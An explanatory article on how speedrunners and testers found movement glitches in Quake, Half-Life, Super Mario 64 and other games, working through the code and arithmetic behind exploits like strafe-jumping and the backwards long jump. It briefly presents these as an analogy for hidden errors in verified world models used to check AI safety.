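# Video game glitches found by speedrunners and automated testers, and what they show about checking AI against a model of the world

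## How a game moves its characters, and what speedrunners do with it

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game, or a set part of one, as fast as possible under agreed rules. Players have recorded and compared speedruns since the early 1990s, and many of the fastest depend on glitches, behaviours that the game's makers did not intend. A glitch may let a character run faster than the designers' limit, or pass through a wall and skip several hours of play. People found glitches by hand until the 2010s, when search programs and learning agents began finding them as well. Some game studios now use such agents as testers.

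Some AI safety researchers hope to prove that an AI system is safe using a mathematical description of its environment, called a verified world model. Nobody knows how many errors such a description would contain or how long they would stay hidden. The record of glitches in old console games interests people outside games because it looks like a small, early trial of the same problem. A game's simulated physics is a program that stays fixed after release, the objective is simple because a clock shows whether a trick helped, and many people have been searching the best-loved games for twenty years or more. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because speedrunners look for errors that save time and have much less reason to write down the others.

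### One frame

A game engine is the part of the program that moves objects, detects contact and applies the rules. *Game Loop*, a chapter of the textbook *Game Programming Patterns*, describes its basic structure as a loop that reads the player's input, advances the simulated world by one step and draws the result. The loop does not wait for input, so the world keeps moving even when the player presses nothing. Each pass through the loop is called a frame. Nintendo's Super Mario 64 (1996) runs at thirty frames a second. Many games run at sixty, which leaves about 16 milliseconds for all the work of a frame.

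The engine starts by recording which buttons are down. Many actions respond only to a new press, so it also compares these buttons with the ones that were down on the previous frame. According to Ukikipedia, a wiki about Super Mario 64, a button that is down on two consecutive frames normally counts as held, even if the player let go and pressed it again in between. Pausing the game separates the two frames and changes nothing else. TASVideos' *Common tricks*, a guide for people who build runs frame by frame, recommends pausing to fit in more presses than the game would otherwise register.

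The players who maintain Sonic Retro, a wiki on Sega's Sonic games, have worked out how Sonic the Hedgehog calculates velocity. While the player holds the direction of travel, the engine adds 0.046875 to Sonic's ground speed, measured in pixels per frame, on every frame. Pressing the opposite way changes the speed by 0.5 a frame, so he turns quickly. With no direction pressed, friction takes off 0.046875 a frame. On a slope, the engine multiplies ground speed by the cosine of the slope's angle to get horizontal speed and by the negative of the sine to get vertical speed.

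Then the engine applies the speed cap, which limits how fast a character can move. Sonic's cap is 6 pixels per frame, so if adding the acceleration brings his speed above 6, the engine sets it to 6. From a standstill, he takes 128 frames to reach the cap, a little over two seconds at sixty frames a second.

The game then moves the character. Engines do this differently, and the differences matter a great deal for glitches. The simplest method adds the velocity to the position, so the character skips the points between its old place and its new one. *Celeste & TowerFall Physics*, by the developer Maddy Makes Games, describes the more careful method in Celeste, a 2018 platform game. The engine moves the character one pixel at a time and checks the next pixel for a solid object before each move. Positions are whole numbers, so the engine adds up fractions of a pixel in a remainder until they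 round to a full pixel. Super Mario 64's method falls between these two. It normally splits each frame's movement on the ground or in the air into four quarter steps and checks for floors, walls and ceilings at each, according to Ukikipedia's *Movement steps*. The quarter steps do not check for contact with objects such as enemies. Super Mario Sunshine, its 2002 successor, also checks its physics four times a frame but reads the buttons only once, according to SMS Community's *Quarterframes*.

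Games usually test for contact by comparing simple boxes, because comparing the drawn shapes pixel by pixel takes too much computation. If a character's box overlaps something solid, the engine pushes the character out. A moving block in Celeste pushes the character just far enough to sit flush with the block's leading edge. If a second solid object is in the way, the character dies by default. Sonic Retro's *SPG:Main Game Loop* explains that in the Sonic games the player's code runs first, and each solid object then runs its own code to push the player out. The player's code therefore doesn't have to check every object.

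Real engines depart from this order. Super Mario 64 handles special floors such as lava first, then objects, then the code for Mario's current action, such as walking or diving. That code can switch him to another action and run the new one within the same frame. Ukikipedia's *Action* notes that an endless chain of such switches is possible in theory but that nobody has found one. Although players can read the source code, they have not proved that no such chain can occur in the game.

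### Same inputs, same result

Most of these games are deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and the same inputs on the same frames always lead to the same outcome. Events that look like luck, such as a monster's movement or a dropped item, are also calculated. According to TASVideos, the player is the only true source of randomness in a console game.

Determinism was easy to get when programmers knew exactly which processor a game would run on. Modern computers vary in speed, and a game can lose determinism if its engine takes bigger steps on slower machines to keep up with real time. In an example from Game Programming Patterns, a fast machine updates a flying bullet fifty times while a slow one updates it five times. Each update adds a small rounding error, so the bullet ends up in different places on the two machines. The usual fix is to keep every update the same length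 and let only the drawing rate vary.

In a deterministic game, a player who finds a glitch can write down the inputs, and anyone who repeats them exactly from the same starting state will see it too. Doom, the 1993 shooting game around which the first large speedrunning community formed, could record "demos", small files that hold the player's inputs instead of video, and replay them exactly. The whole starting state has to match, including parts that players can't see. Many games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a console of the 1980s, carry a leftover fraction of a pixel from one level into the next, and recorded inputs can go wrong if that fraction differs.

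### Where glitches come from

Some glitches are plain coding mistakes. Volunteers have turned the machine code of Super Mario 64 back into readable source, and Super Mario 64 Source's *mario_step.c File Reference* marks errors in the routines that move Mario. One piece of code compares heights as floating-point numbers, while the routine that finds the floor uses 16-bit integers, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. Beyond that range the integer wraps round, and the two pieces of code use different heights for the same character. Players call the result an overflow jump. Another line refers to the wrong ceiling, and Mario can snap upwards to hang from it. Two of the marked mistakes have no effect. Mistakes can also hurt the player. In Battletoads (1991), an error stops the second player from moving in one level, so two people cannot finish it together.

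Other glitches come from deliberate simplifications. Old consoles had little processing power, so programmers saved calculations by using a simpler test in place of the correct one. In Super Mario Bros. 2, being close enough to the top of an enemy counts as standing on it, so a player who jumps at the right spot beside the enemy can jump again in mid-air. In Rygar, ducking counts as being on the ground, so a player who alternates walking and ducking can walk off a cliff without falling. Sometimes it is hard to tell whether the programmer simplified on purpose or made a mistake. Critpoints' *Glitches augment games* (2015) describes a common way to program movement, in which holding forward adds a fixed speed forwards and holding sideways adds the same speed sideways. By Pythagoras' theorem, a character who does both moves √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Players of Doom and GoldenEye used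 this constantly.

The hardest glitches to foresee come from combinations of rules that each work on their own. In Mega Man, pausing freezes bullets in place, and a target that has just been hit is briefly invulnerable. But the invulnerability timer keeps running during the pause, so a player who pauses at the right time can make one shot hit repeatedly.

Sonic's speed cap fails in a similar way. A spring can throw him forward at more than 6 pixels per frame. If the player then presses the direction of travel, the engine adds the acceleration and cuts the total to 6 because it is above the cap, so pressing forward slows him down. Sonic CD added a dash that starts at 12 pixels per frame, and its programmers changed the rule so that the cap no longer cut such speeds, but only for running on the ground. If Sonic dashes off a cliff with the direction held, his speed still falls to 6 as he leaves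 the edge. Sonic Retro's players found this by studying the game closely.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of ways rules can combine. An engine with fifty rules has 1,225 pairs of them. Differences in timing and groups of three add more combinations.

### Speedrunning as an organised practice

Competitive speedrunning developed around Doom. In November 1994 a player set up COMPET-N, a website that ranked completion times for Doom's levels. Similar sites followed for Quake, a 1996 shooting game from the same studio, and two of them merged in 1998 into Speed Demos Archive, which later accepted runs of any game.

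Twin Galaxies, the older authority on video game records, banned glitches from its early leaderboards. It also often kept submitted videos private, so other players could not learn how a record holder had done it. Speed Demos Archive allowed glitches and published the runs. Quake players already relied on movement techniques the developers had not planned, so a ban would have ruled out much of how they played. The Archive's rules gave players a reason to search for glitches, which could save time in a run, and let everyone copy the ones others found. As players moved to independent leaderboards, glitches became normal.

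Today most communities post their times on Speedrun.com, founded in 2014, which covered more than 20,000 games by July 2021. Each game has its own volunteer moderators, who review the video of a run, often time it again, and look for cheating such as splicing separate recordings together. Players compete in categories. In an any% run, the player only has to reach the end, normally with glitches allowed. A 100% run requires everything the game counts towards completion, and a glitchless run excludes glitches. Some members, called glitch hunters, look for new glitches instead of racing.

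Speedrunners also need a rule for timing their runs. At the end of a level, Sonic awards a time bonus and counts it down on screen at 100 points per frame, and players cannot skip the count. Finishing at exactly thirty seconds earns a much smaller bonus than finishing slightly faster, so a player about to finish after 24 seconds would save real time by standing still until the clock reads thirty. Speed Demos Archive's *Sonic the Hedgehog/Game Mechanics and Glitches* records that players found this silly and agreed to add up the in-game times of the levels instead.

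### What counts as glitchless

Players need to define a glitch for the glitchless category, and they disagree on the definition. yoshi.science's *Glitch List*, a page by players of Yoshi games, gives two common opinions. Some players count anything unintentional as a glitch. Others count only cases where the game loads wrong or nonexistent data, as when the garbled creature MissingNo. appears in Pokémon. A jump to a place the designers meant players to reach only by cannon is a glitch under the first definition and probably not under the second.

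A movement that breaks real physics isn't necessarily a glitch, because designers include some of these departures on purpose. *Celeste & Forgiveness*, by the developer Maddy Makes Games, describes how a character can still jump shortly after leaving a ledge and can push off a wall from two pixels away. Someone who knew only the code might mistake both for errors.

In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, the philosopher Martin Ricksand uses The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time as his test case. The game's players voted on the rules for glitchless runs and published lists of permitted and banned techniques, based on the principle "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends". They also split the glitchless category in two, and one half permits techniques that the other forbids.

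The trouble lies with techniques that use working parts of the game in ways nobody planned. Link, the hero, can hold a bomb while he jumps, and the explosion carries him further. He can die on purpose, because the game then returns him to a fixed place that may be closer to his next goal. The programmers surely meant explosions to push people and death to move Link, so nothing has malfunctioned. Ricksand borrows a distinction from EZScape, a maker of videos on the subject, who calls it a glitch when an unintended mechanic gives an unintended result and an exploit when an intended mechanic does. (Most writing on software uses "exploit" more broadly, for any error that someone uses on purpose.)

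Ricksand then tries to derive the line from theories of sport. If the code is the rulebook, players cannot break the rules, so walking through walls is legal, and so is using the cheat codes that programmers put in the game. If the rules are whatever players agree on, the agreement works but has no reason behind it, and the same run may be a record one year and invalid the next. If the rules follow from the purpose of the game, they forbid deliberately dying and much else that players now accept.

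The first of these results matters most for finding glitches by machine, because it means that the code alone cannot identify them. Information about how the game is meant to behave has to come from outside the program.

Ricksand's own rule allows a technique if it contradicts nothing that the story makes true about the fictional world. The bomb jump is allowed because explosions push people in Link's world too, but walking through an ordinary wall is not. This rule is clearer than a vote, but it doesn't settle every case. Ricksand cannot say with confidence whether Link should gain distance by swinging his sword in mid-air, and a stubborn fan could call every glitch magic. The rule doesn't help with abstract games that have no story. It would also disqualify most of the runs on the current glitchless lists, which Ricksand accepts.

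## Gaining speed beyond the limit in Quake

Doom players could gain extra speed by holding forward and sideways together, which they called strafe-running. id Software, the studio behind Doom, considered this a bug and kept it out of Quake. "We actually wrote it correctly so it was never a possibility," John Cash of id said in an interview reprinted by Speed Demos Archive. Quake combines the two keys into a single desired velocity and caps it at 320 units per second, so running diagonally gives no extra speed. Even so, players were exceeding that limit by the autumn of 1997.

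### The limit in the air

The error is in the few lines of code that accelerate a player in mid-air. *QW physics air*, a QWiki page by players of QuakeWorld, the version of Quake for internet play, explains them. On every frame, the engine calculates a wished velocity by adding two horizontal vectors, one along the player's line of sight for the forward key and one at right angles to it for the sideways key. The engine shortens this velocity to 320 if it is longer, then splits it into a wished direction, which has length one, and a wished speed, normally 320. In the air, the engine lets the player steer with a wished speed of only 30.

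1. Find the projection of the current velocity on the wished direction, which is the part of the velocity that points that way. For a speed v at an angle γ to the wished direction, the projection is v × cos γ.
2. Subtract the projection from 30.
3. If the result is zero or less, leave the velocity alone.
4. Otherwise add the result to the velocity, in the wished direction, up to a maximum of 10 × 320 × T, where T is the length of a frame in seconds.

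At 77 frames per second, T is 0.013, so the maximum in the last step is 41.6. This maximum only matters when the player pushes partly backwards.

If a player flying north at 320 holds forward, the projection is 320, the subtraction gives −290, and the engine adds nothing. Anyone who tested the limit this way would conclude that it works. But if the same player tries to go east, the projection is zero, because none of the northward motion points east, and the engine adds the full 30. The two speeds are at right angles, so the total becomes √(320² + 30²), or about 321.4. These four steps limit the speed in the wished direction but not the total speed. Strafe-running had also come from adding two speeds at right angles. id had stopped players from doing that with the keys, but the new code let them do a smaller version of it on every frame.

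The gain at any angle follows from the law of cosines. As long as the maximum in step 4 doesn't apply, the engine adds 30 − v cos γ in the wished direction, and the new speed satisfies

v_new² = v² + 900 − (v cos γ)².

The last term can only reduce the total, so the best angle is the one at which it vanishes, 90 degrees. Then v_new² = v² + 900. Each frame adds 900 to the square of the speed, so a player who starts from rest has v² = 900n after n frames. In t seconds there are t/T frames, which gives

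v = 30 × √(t/T).

Speed gained this way has no upper bound, although it grows more slowly as it rises. At 320 units per second a perfect frame adds about 1.4, and at 640 about 0.7. Going from 320 to 640 takes (640² − 320²)/900 ≈ 341 frames, or about 4.4 seconds at 77 frames per second. QWiki gives a speed of 200 after 58 seconds, which must be a mistake, because the formula gives about 2,000 for that time and 200 after little more than half a second.

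The running limit of 320 does not appear in the formula, so players would gain as much speed per frame in the air if a server lowered it to 250. The gain shrinks only when the limit is below about 231, because the maximum in step 4 then falls under 30. The frame length does appear in the formula, so players accelerate faster in a game that updates more often. Going from 72 to 77 frames per second raises the acceleration by 7.7 per cent.

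In practice nobody reaches the formula's speeds, because the best angle keeps changing. Every addition turns the player's velocity towards the wished direction, by 5.4 degrees a frame at a speed of 320, so the player has to keep turning the wished direction away by the same amount. That is over 400 degrees a second, which would send the player round in circles. To move forward, players hold one sideways key and turn the mouse the same way, then swap sides. They turn more gently and gain less speed. The usable range of angles is also narrow. KZ-Rush, a site about long jumps in Counter-Strike, calculated the range from the code of Half-Life, which Valve built on a licensed Quake engine. At a speed of 275, an angle below 83.74 degrees gains nothing, 88.96 degrees gains the most, and anything above 92.61 degrees loses speed. At 340 the range is narrower.

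The blog post *The Mathematics of B-Hopping* suggests that programmers limited the projection instead of the speed because they wanted to limit what players could do with their own keys while still letting explosions throw them faster. That is a guess about id's reasons, but it fits the code, since step 3 never takes speed away. Quake's rule therefore avoids a fault in Sonic's cap, which cuts his total speed and so slows him down if the player presses forward after a spring launches him.

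### Landing without slowing down

Speed gained in the air helps little if the player loses it on landing. *Quake studies* (Pitkänen, 2020) quotes the function that applies ground friction in Quake. Each frame, the function removes a fixed proportion of the player's speed. Below a threshold speed, it removes a constant amount instead, so that the player comes to a stop. With the Half-Life settings that KZ-Rush uses, at 100 frames per second, the proportion is 4 per cent a frame. A player running at 250 slows to 240, and the acceleration code then restores the lost 10.

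The order of operations within a frame lets a player avoid friction. Valve's *pm_shared.c* (1999), the file that moves players in Half-Life, first checks whether the player is standing on something. It then runs the jump code, which immediately marks the player as airborne, and afterwards applies friction to players who are still on the ground. So a player who jumps on the first frame after landing skips friction completely, and the air rules apply for the rest of that frame. Jumping one frame late loses 4 per cent of the player's speed, which is 13.6 units per second at a speed of 340. The best possible frame in the air gains about 1.3 at that speed, so it takes about ten of them to make up the loss.

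Quake's programmers anticipated some of this. The jump code ignores a button that the player has held down since the last jump, and the comment beside that line reads "don't pogo stick". According to QWiki's *Bunnyhop*, QuakeWorld players get around this by releasing the button in mid-air, then pressing it again and holding it until they land. In Half-Life, a press in mid-air counts as used, so the player has to press again at the right moment, within a sixty-sixth of a second on a server that updates 66 times a second. Valve Developer Community's *Bunnyhop* says players commonly assign the jump to the mouse wheel, which sends a burst of presses as it turns.

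### How players found it

Quake done Quick, a team that recorded fast runs through the whole of Quake, published the discovery on 12 October 1997. In *Zigzagging Through A Strange Universe*, Bailey (1997) describes his work for the team as experimental physics in a new universe. He ran around and blew things up in the game with a few of the engine's internal numbers showing on the screen.

Bailey describes zigzagging, in which the player runs forward and taps left and right alternately as fast as possible. He says this raises the speed from the intended 320 to as much as 410, but he also puts the best gain at about 22 per cent, which would be 390. On the ground, the engine uses the same subtraction as in the air, with the full running speed in place of 30, so a player who pushes at an angle to their motion can again gain speed. But friction acts on every frame and limits how fast the player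 can go. In Counter-Strike, where the running limit is 250, KZ-Rush found that no angle adds speed on the ground beyond about 278.

In Bailey's second technique, bunny-hopping, the player strafes left and jumps, then strafes right and jumps on landing, and keeps alternating. He reported speeds of about 380 within a few jumps and ranked it below the best zigzagging. He explained it only as a way to spend less time on the ground.

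The team had therefore found the error but missed most of the speed it could give. Under the QuakeWorld code, a player who follows Bailey's recipe gains speed only on the ground. Holding forward and sideways together puts the wished direction at about 45 degrees to the motion, so in mid-air the projection is far above 30 and the player gains nothing. Later players let go of the forward key and turned while in the air. According to QWiki, this version gives a speed of more than 500 on the first jump and has no limit after that. QWiki also says that players invented most of the techniques before 1998 and all of them by 2003.

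At least two other players, Andrew Crawshaw and Ben Kovalik, had discovered zigzagging independently by the time Bailey wrote. In little more than a year, several people had found the first form of the exploit in a popular game. Players took longer to use it in speedruns. SourceRuns' *Bunnyhopping*, a page on a wiki by speedrunners of Valve's games, identifies Quake done Quick Lite, from September 1998, as the first run with bunny-hopping.

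### id tries to remove it

id's own attitude varied. DondeQ2's *Future Games* (2017) reposts an old note from the Quake done Quick team about the work log of John Carmack, id's lead programmer. In an entry for 7 September, Carmack wondered about adding "track and field style faster running" to his next engine. The team was amused, since Quake seemed to have it already.

By 1999 Carmack was working on Quake III Arena and wanted to remove strafe jumping. "Strafe jumping is an exploitable bug," he wrote on 3 June (*John Carmack Archive .plan 1999*). He did not think the time people had spent practicing it justified keeping it. He tried two remedies. One was a change to the movement code that made the trick impossible, but he thought it spoiled normal running. The other was a minimum delay of 250 milliseconds between landing and jumping again, which brought him a lot of hate mail. Some of the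 more reasonable messages persuaded him that one immediate jump might matter to the game, and in his 27 June entry he allowed a single jump without the delay.

The first remedy is still in the source code of Quake III, which id released in 2005. *What is Strafe Jumping?*, by Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin, describes two versions of the acceleration function there. The active one limits the projection, as before. The other is switched off, with the comment "proper way (avoids strafe jump maxspeed bug), but feels bad". It subtracts the player's whole velocity from the wished velocity and pushes the player along the difference. The new velocity then lies on the straight line between the old one and the wished one, so the new speed can't exceed the larger of those two speeds. This proves that the player's own keys could never take them past the limit. But it also means that a player thrown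 forward at 600 by a rocket would slow down by pressing forward, as Sonic does.

id knew of the error, had a correct fix and chose not to ship it. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin credit the trick's survival largely to the players who defended it. Carmack's log gives a narrower picture, in which players' complaints softened the jump delay and his own dislike of the result ended the deeper fix. The same paper's introduction also says that the trick works because the engine miscalculates ground friction. Its own reading of the code places the error in the acceleration function, and that reading agrees with the algebra.

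Carmack had already seen how players react to such changes. In 1998 a patch to Quake II gave players more control in the air and a boost when they jumped off the top of a ramp. Players objected, and the next day id let each server choose whether to use the new rules. Carmack conceded that small changes to physics "can have lots of unintended effects".

After that the trick became part of the game. Quake III's level designers built gaps that only a strafe jump could cross. On one map, a jump from a bridge gets the player to an especially powerful gun in under three seconds, while the way round takes ten to fifteen. Quake Live, a 2010 version of Quake III, has official tutorials on the trick. Players of Tribes similarly gained speed by gliding down slopes, which the developers documented and supported from Tribes 2 onwards, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Old News*. The Quake movement code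 that Carmack called a bug in 1999 became a feature without anyone rewriting it, which is a clear example of Ricksand's point that code alone cannot identify a glitch.

### Valve's limits, and the exploit one of them created

Valve tried harder to stop bunny-hopping. The 1999 Half-Life code caps velocity at a value SourceRuns gives as 2,000, but it applies the cap to each axis of the map separately, so a player moving diagonally could reach 2,828. Later versions of Half-Life slow a player who jumps at more than 544. This limit doesn't cover crouching, so speedrunners avoid it with a crouching move called the duck-roll.

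Half-Life 2 (2004) had a different way to gain speed. A player who jumps while holding forward gets a small boost, and jumping again immediately keeps it and adds another. When Valve moved the game to the newer Orange Box version of its engine, it added a limit to stop the boosts from adding up. SourceRuns' *Accelerated Back Hopping* goes through the code to explain how this limit created a new, faster exploit.

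On each jump the new code works out the boost and adds it to the player's speed. If the total is over a limit, it subtracts the excess from the boost. The limit L depends on what the player is doing, and is 209 for a crouching player and 352 for a sprinting one. For a player already moving at a speed v above the limit, the boost b becomes b − (b + v − L), which is L − v, a negative number. The engine then applies this boost in the direction the player is facing. If the player faces the way they are moving, a negative boost is a brake, and one jump brings them back to the limit. But the code never checks which way the player is moving. For a player who has turned round in the air and is travelling backwards, a push against the facing direction is a push along the direction of travel, and the speed becomes

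v + (v − L) = 2v − L.

A player who makes a sprinting jump at 352, turns round and lands crouching, with no direction keys held, is 143 over the limit of 209, so the next jump is at 495. The two after that are at 781 and 1,353. (SourceRuns gives 1,360 for the last of these because of a small subtraction error.) The excess over the limit doubles with every perfect jump, because the engine's braking force grows with the excess and here speeds the player up. At this rate the fifth jump would pass 3,500, the game's overall maximum, and a player in the forum thread *Talking about the speed of ABH in HL2 4104(probably) and later* reports having reached it. By the QuakeWorld formula, a bunny-hopper would need nearly three minutes of perfect steering to go from 352 to 3,500.

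The trick also works forwards. When a player jumps while holding the backward key, the code reverses the boost's sign so that it pushes backwards. This also reverses the brake, so a player who is moving forwards too fast and taps backward while jumping gains the excess as extra forward speed. The backwards version, which SourceRuns credits to the players Spider-Waffle and Hlook, became the main way of moving in speedruns on that engine. Super Mario 64's backwards long jump also depends on a speed limit that fails in one direction.

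Valve Developer Community, a wiki about Valve's engines, gives the same explanation of the oversight. It adds that Valve's later games made hopping harder and less effective, but not impossible. In Counter-Strike: Source the engine limits a player's actual speed in the air to 110 per cent of the maximum running speed, whichever way the player faces. Many players still wanted to hop, and in August 2010 Valve added a setting that turns the limit off. Some servers now run only courses for bunny-hopping races.

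## Speed limits that check only one direction

Valve's limit on jumping in Half-Life 2 failed for players who travelled backwards. About a decade earlier, Nintendo's programmers had made a similar mistake in Super Mario 64. The resulting glitch, which players call the backwards long jump, is the most famous way to gain extreme speed in that game.

A long jump is a low, far leap that Mario makes when the player crouches and jumps while running. The engine stores his speed as a single number, in units per frame, which is positive when he moves the way he faces and negative when he moves backwards. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)*, a wiki page about programming errors in the game, reprints the four-step code that starts a long jump.

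1. Set Mario's vertical speed to 30.
2. Mark the jump as slow unless his speed is above 16.
3. Multiply his speed by 1.5.
4. If the result is above 48, set it to 48.

If Mario runs at 40, the multiplication gives 60 and the last step cuts it to 48. If he moves backwards at 40, the multiplication gives −60, which is below 48, so the last step leaves it unchanged. The second step has the same fault, since it would mark a backward jump at 1,000 units per frame as slow.

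### The limit that usually works

Super Mario 64 limits both forward and backward speed, but by different methods. Inverse's *Super Mario 3D All-Stars includes the wrong version of Super Mario 64* gives the common but mistaken account that Nintendo capped forward speed and failed to cap backward speed. According to Ukikipedia's *Straining*, on every frame that Mario is in the air, the engine moves his speed 0.35 towards zero and then adds up to 1.5 in the direction of the control stick. If he is then going backwards faster than 16, it reduces his speed by 2.

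A player who holds the stick fully back gains 1.15 units of backward speed per frame at low speeds and loses 0.85 per frame above 16, so Mario's backward speed hovers just under 16. Ukikipedia calls this a soft cap, in contrast to the hard cap of 48 on forward long jumps. The soft cap works as long as the drag has time to act.

Suppose Mario starts a long jump with a backward speed of s and spends n frames in the air. The multiplication adds s/2 and the drag takes away 0.85n, so he lands at 1.5s − 0.85n. He has gained speed if

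n < s / 1.7.

Ordinary movement won't take him past a speed of 16, so the first jump must last nine frames or fewer. If the player lets go of the stick, he loses 2.35 units of speed per frame, and the jump must last three frames or fewer.

A normal long jump lasts far longer. Mario takes off with a vertical speed of 30, and the decompiled source subtracts 2 from it on each frame of a long jump, so on level ground he lands after 31 frames, a little over a second. The drag brings his speed back to 16 within the first ten frames, so a player who keeps jumping backwards on level ground never goes any faster.

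### Stairs, slopes and low ceilings

To beat the drag, players need something that ends the jump early, and Ukikipedia sorts backwards long jumps by what they use. On a steep slope, the ground behind Mario is higher, so he usually lands at once. Stairs work the same way unless a vertical wall sticks out of them and keeps him from reaching the higher step. A rising lift catches him from below. Under a low ceiling, he hits his head and starts to fall sooner. Players can also use two floors of slightly different heights, steering Mario up to the higher one during the jump and letting him drop to the lower one on the next frame.

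The table shows Mario's backward speed after successive jumps of one, five and nine frames. The figures are for a player who holds the stick back and starts at 15.99, and they leave out any slowing on the ground between jumps.

| Jumps made | 1 frame in the air | 5 frames | 9 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 19.7 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| 3 | 49.9 | 33.8 | 17.6 |
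| 5 | 110 | 65 | 21 |
| 10 | 826 | 440 | 55 |
| 15 | 6,259 | 3,288 | 317 |

With jumps of ten frames or more, his speed stays at 16 or below. In the one-frame column, the gain is 45 per cent on the first jump and approaches 50 per cent on later jumps, matching the 45 to 50 per cent that TASVideos reports.

The speed gained from the multiplication grows with Mario's speed and the drag does not, so the trick gets easier as he speeds up. By the same arithmetic, once his backward speed exceeds about 53, even a full 31-frame jump on level ground adds speed.

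Skilled players ease the stick off just before 16 to start at 15.99, because past 16 extra drag drops Mario to about 14. Every later jump multiplies that loss, and with one-frame jumps he ends up about 14 per cent slower.

Each jump needs a new button press, which limits the player to 15 jumps a second. Pausing the game between frames lets players fit in extra presses, raising the limit to 30 jumps per second of game time. Even at 15 a second, one-frame jumps would take Mario to about 130 times the forward speed cap within one second.

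Slopes and stairs soon run out, and Mario may hit the edge of the map, but a lift lets him keep jumping for as long as it moves. His speed is then limited only by how the console stores numbers. TASVideos gives the largest speed as about 2.29 × 10³⁸. Multiplying that by 1.5 again would exceed 3.40 × 10³⁸, the most a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. From a speed of 16, Mario would need a little over 200 one-frame jumps to reach the largest speed.

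When the player stops jumping, Mario shoots off backwards. Players can still steer him with another quirk that The Cutting Room Floor describes. If Mario stops to read a sign, the engine holds him still but keeps his speed, so he can then set off in a new direction as fast as before.

### From seventy stars to none

Super Mario 64 has 120 stars, and Nintendo intended players to collect at least 70 before finishing the game. Several doors in its castle open only for players with enough stars, and the staircase to the last level is endless for anyone with fewer than 70. Mario can pass through the doors and reach the top of the stairs if he moves fast enough.

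According to SnowyCinema's *Backwards long jump glitch*, the first known description of the trick appeared in the magazine Club Nintendo in November 2000. It explained how to climb the endless stairs with 50 stars. The date is uncertain because the page is only a Wikipedia draft.

The later stages have firmer dates because TASVideos publishes and archives tool-assisted runs, which players build frame by frame. Its first run of the game, from 21 November 2005, finished with 16 stars. It needed 15 to make a rabbit called MIPS appear in the castle basement. Players had found they could merge the rabbit with a door, pick him up on the other side, and use him to push through another door that normally required 30 stars. They used the backwards long jump only later, on the endless stairs.

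Players then worked out how to get through the 30-star door with a backwards long jump, so they no longer needed the rabbit or the 15 stars. A run published on 10 August 2007 finished with one star in 6 minutes 47 seconds. That star came from Dire Dire Docks, a level that blocked the way to the second fight with Bowser, the game's villain. On 7 December 2007, the same two players published a run with no stars, in 5 minutes 47 seconds. In the version people now play by hand, they skip Dire Dire Docks with the jump between two floors, which *The Gold Split Week #21* describes as needing a much more complicated setup.

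Players cut the number of stars they needed to finish the game from 16 to none in a little over two years by finding new places to use a jump they already knew. According to TASVideos, nearly every level has at least one such place, and players probably haven't found them all.

Later runs also skipped one of the two keys that players normally win from Bowser. The first, published on 24 November 2016, took 4 minutes 21 seconds, and the 2021 run took 4 minutes 19 seconds. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario 64* lists a 2012 run that collects 70 stars without the backwards long jump and takes almost 43 minutes, about ten times as long. The backwards long jump accounts for only part of the difference, since the 2016 run also relied on leaving the map.

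People playing by hand are nearly as fast. According to Dot Esports, an 18-year-old player called Suigi finished the game with no stars in 6 minutes 16 seconds on 25 October 2023, using four backwards long jumps to get past the star doors and the endless stairs.

### Nintendo's fix

Nintendo removed the trick from a Japanese edition of the game that added support for a vibrating controller. Players call it the Shindou edition, after the Japanese word for vibration. VGFacts' *Super Mario 64* dates its release to 18 July 1997, about thirteen months after the original. If Club Nintendo's description was the first, Nintendo fixed the error more than three years before anyone explained it in print. It is unclear how Nintendo learned of the error.

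In the decompiled source, the new code sets Mario's speed to zero when he lands from a long jump with a negative speed, so the next jump has no backward speed to multiply. This removes the backwards long jump completely but puts no general lower limit on Mario's speed, so the change is narrower than the cap on backward speed that VGFacts describes.

The fix had little effect on speedrunning, because players could still use the old cartridges. Tool-assisted players used the original Japanese version for their 2016 and 2021 runs. The trick doesn't work in several later releases that Nintendo based on the Shindou edition, including the Chinese version and the 2020 collection Super Mario 3D All-Stars.

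### Other states that escape the limit

Super Mario 64 has other routines with the same gap. When Mario rides a turtle shell, the code caps his speed at 64 but sets no lower limit. On a very steep slope his speed can fall below zero and keep falling, so the player can build up backward speed and then ride off the slope.

Computer-controlled characters can also keep accelerating backwards. Koopa the Quick, a turtle who races Mario, slows by 2 units a frame when a bowling ball is within 400 units and moving at 70 per cent or more of his speed. This works when the ball is rolling ahead of him. But once his speed is negative, even a ball at rest counts as fast enough, so the engine keeps subtracting 2 and he accelerates backwards. Players have caused this by trapping him in a corner with a copy of a bowling ball.

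The limit on forward speed in the air has a different weakness. Above 32, or above 48 in a long jump, drag increases from 0.35 to 1.35 per frame, but holding the stick forward adds 1.5, so Mario still gains 0.15 per frame. In a one-second jump he gains only 4.5, which hardly matters. Players looked for places where a wall or another obstacle holds Mario in mid-air so that he never lands, and after an hour he has gained 16,200. Ukikipedia lists eight methods that work like this. As in the backwards long jump, where drag has too little time to slow Mario, the limit works only if a jump lasts about as long as the programmers expected.

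Nintendo made a comparable mistake in The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker (2002), whose hero, Link, normally sails between islands. TASVideos' *List of terms* describes the superswim, in which the player repeatedly turns Link around in the water by between 135 and 225 degrees, building up more negative speed with each turn. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Movement Mechanics* puts his normal swimming speed at 18. For a superswim, ZeldaSpeedRuns lists only two limits, nearby land and the air meter, and Link drowns when the meter empties. The meter lasts 900 frames, and Link can refill it by swimming close to a shore without climbing out. Once the player stops building up speed and holds the stick fully in one direction, Link loses 3 units of speed per frame.

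A superswim moves Link across the sea much faster than sailing. He can reach an island before the game has loaded it and end up underneath. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wind Waker*, players also use superswims to leave the starting island, which skips the prologue.

In all of these cases, the programmers limited speed in the situations they expected, and the limit failed in one they had not considered. One remedy is to check the speed itself, in either direction, at the single point where the engine uses it to move the character. Half-Life 2's overall maximum of 3,500 is a limit of this general kind, and it held where the special limit on jumping failed. In *Talking about the speed of ABH in HL2 4104(probably) and later*, the player who reached that maximum reported that the engine removed about 3,350 of extra speed at every further jump.

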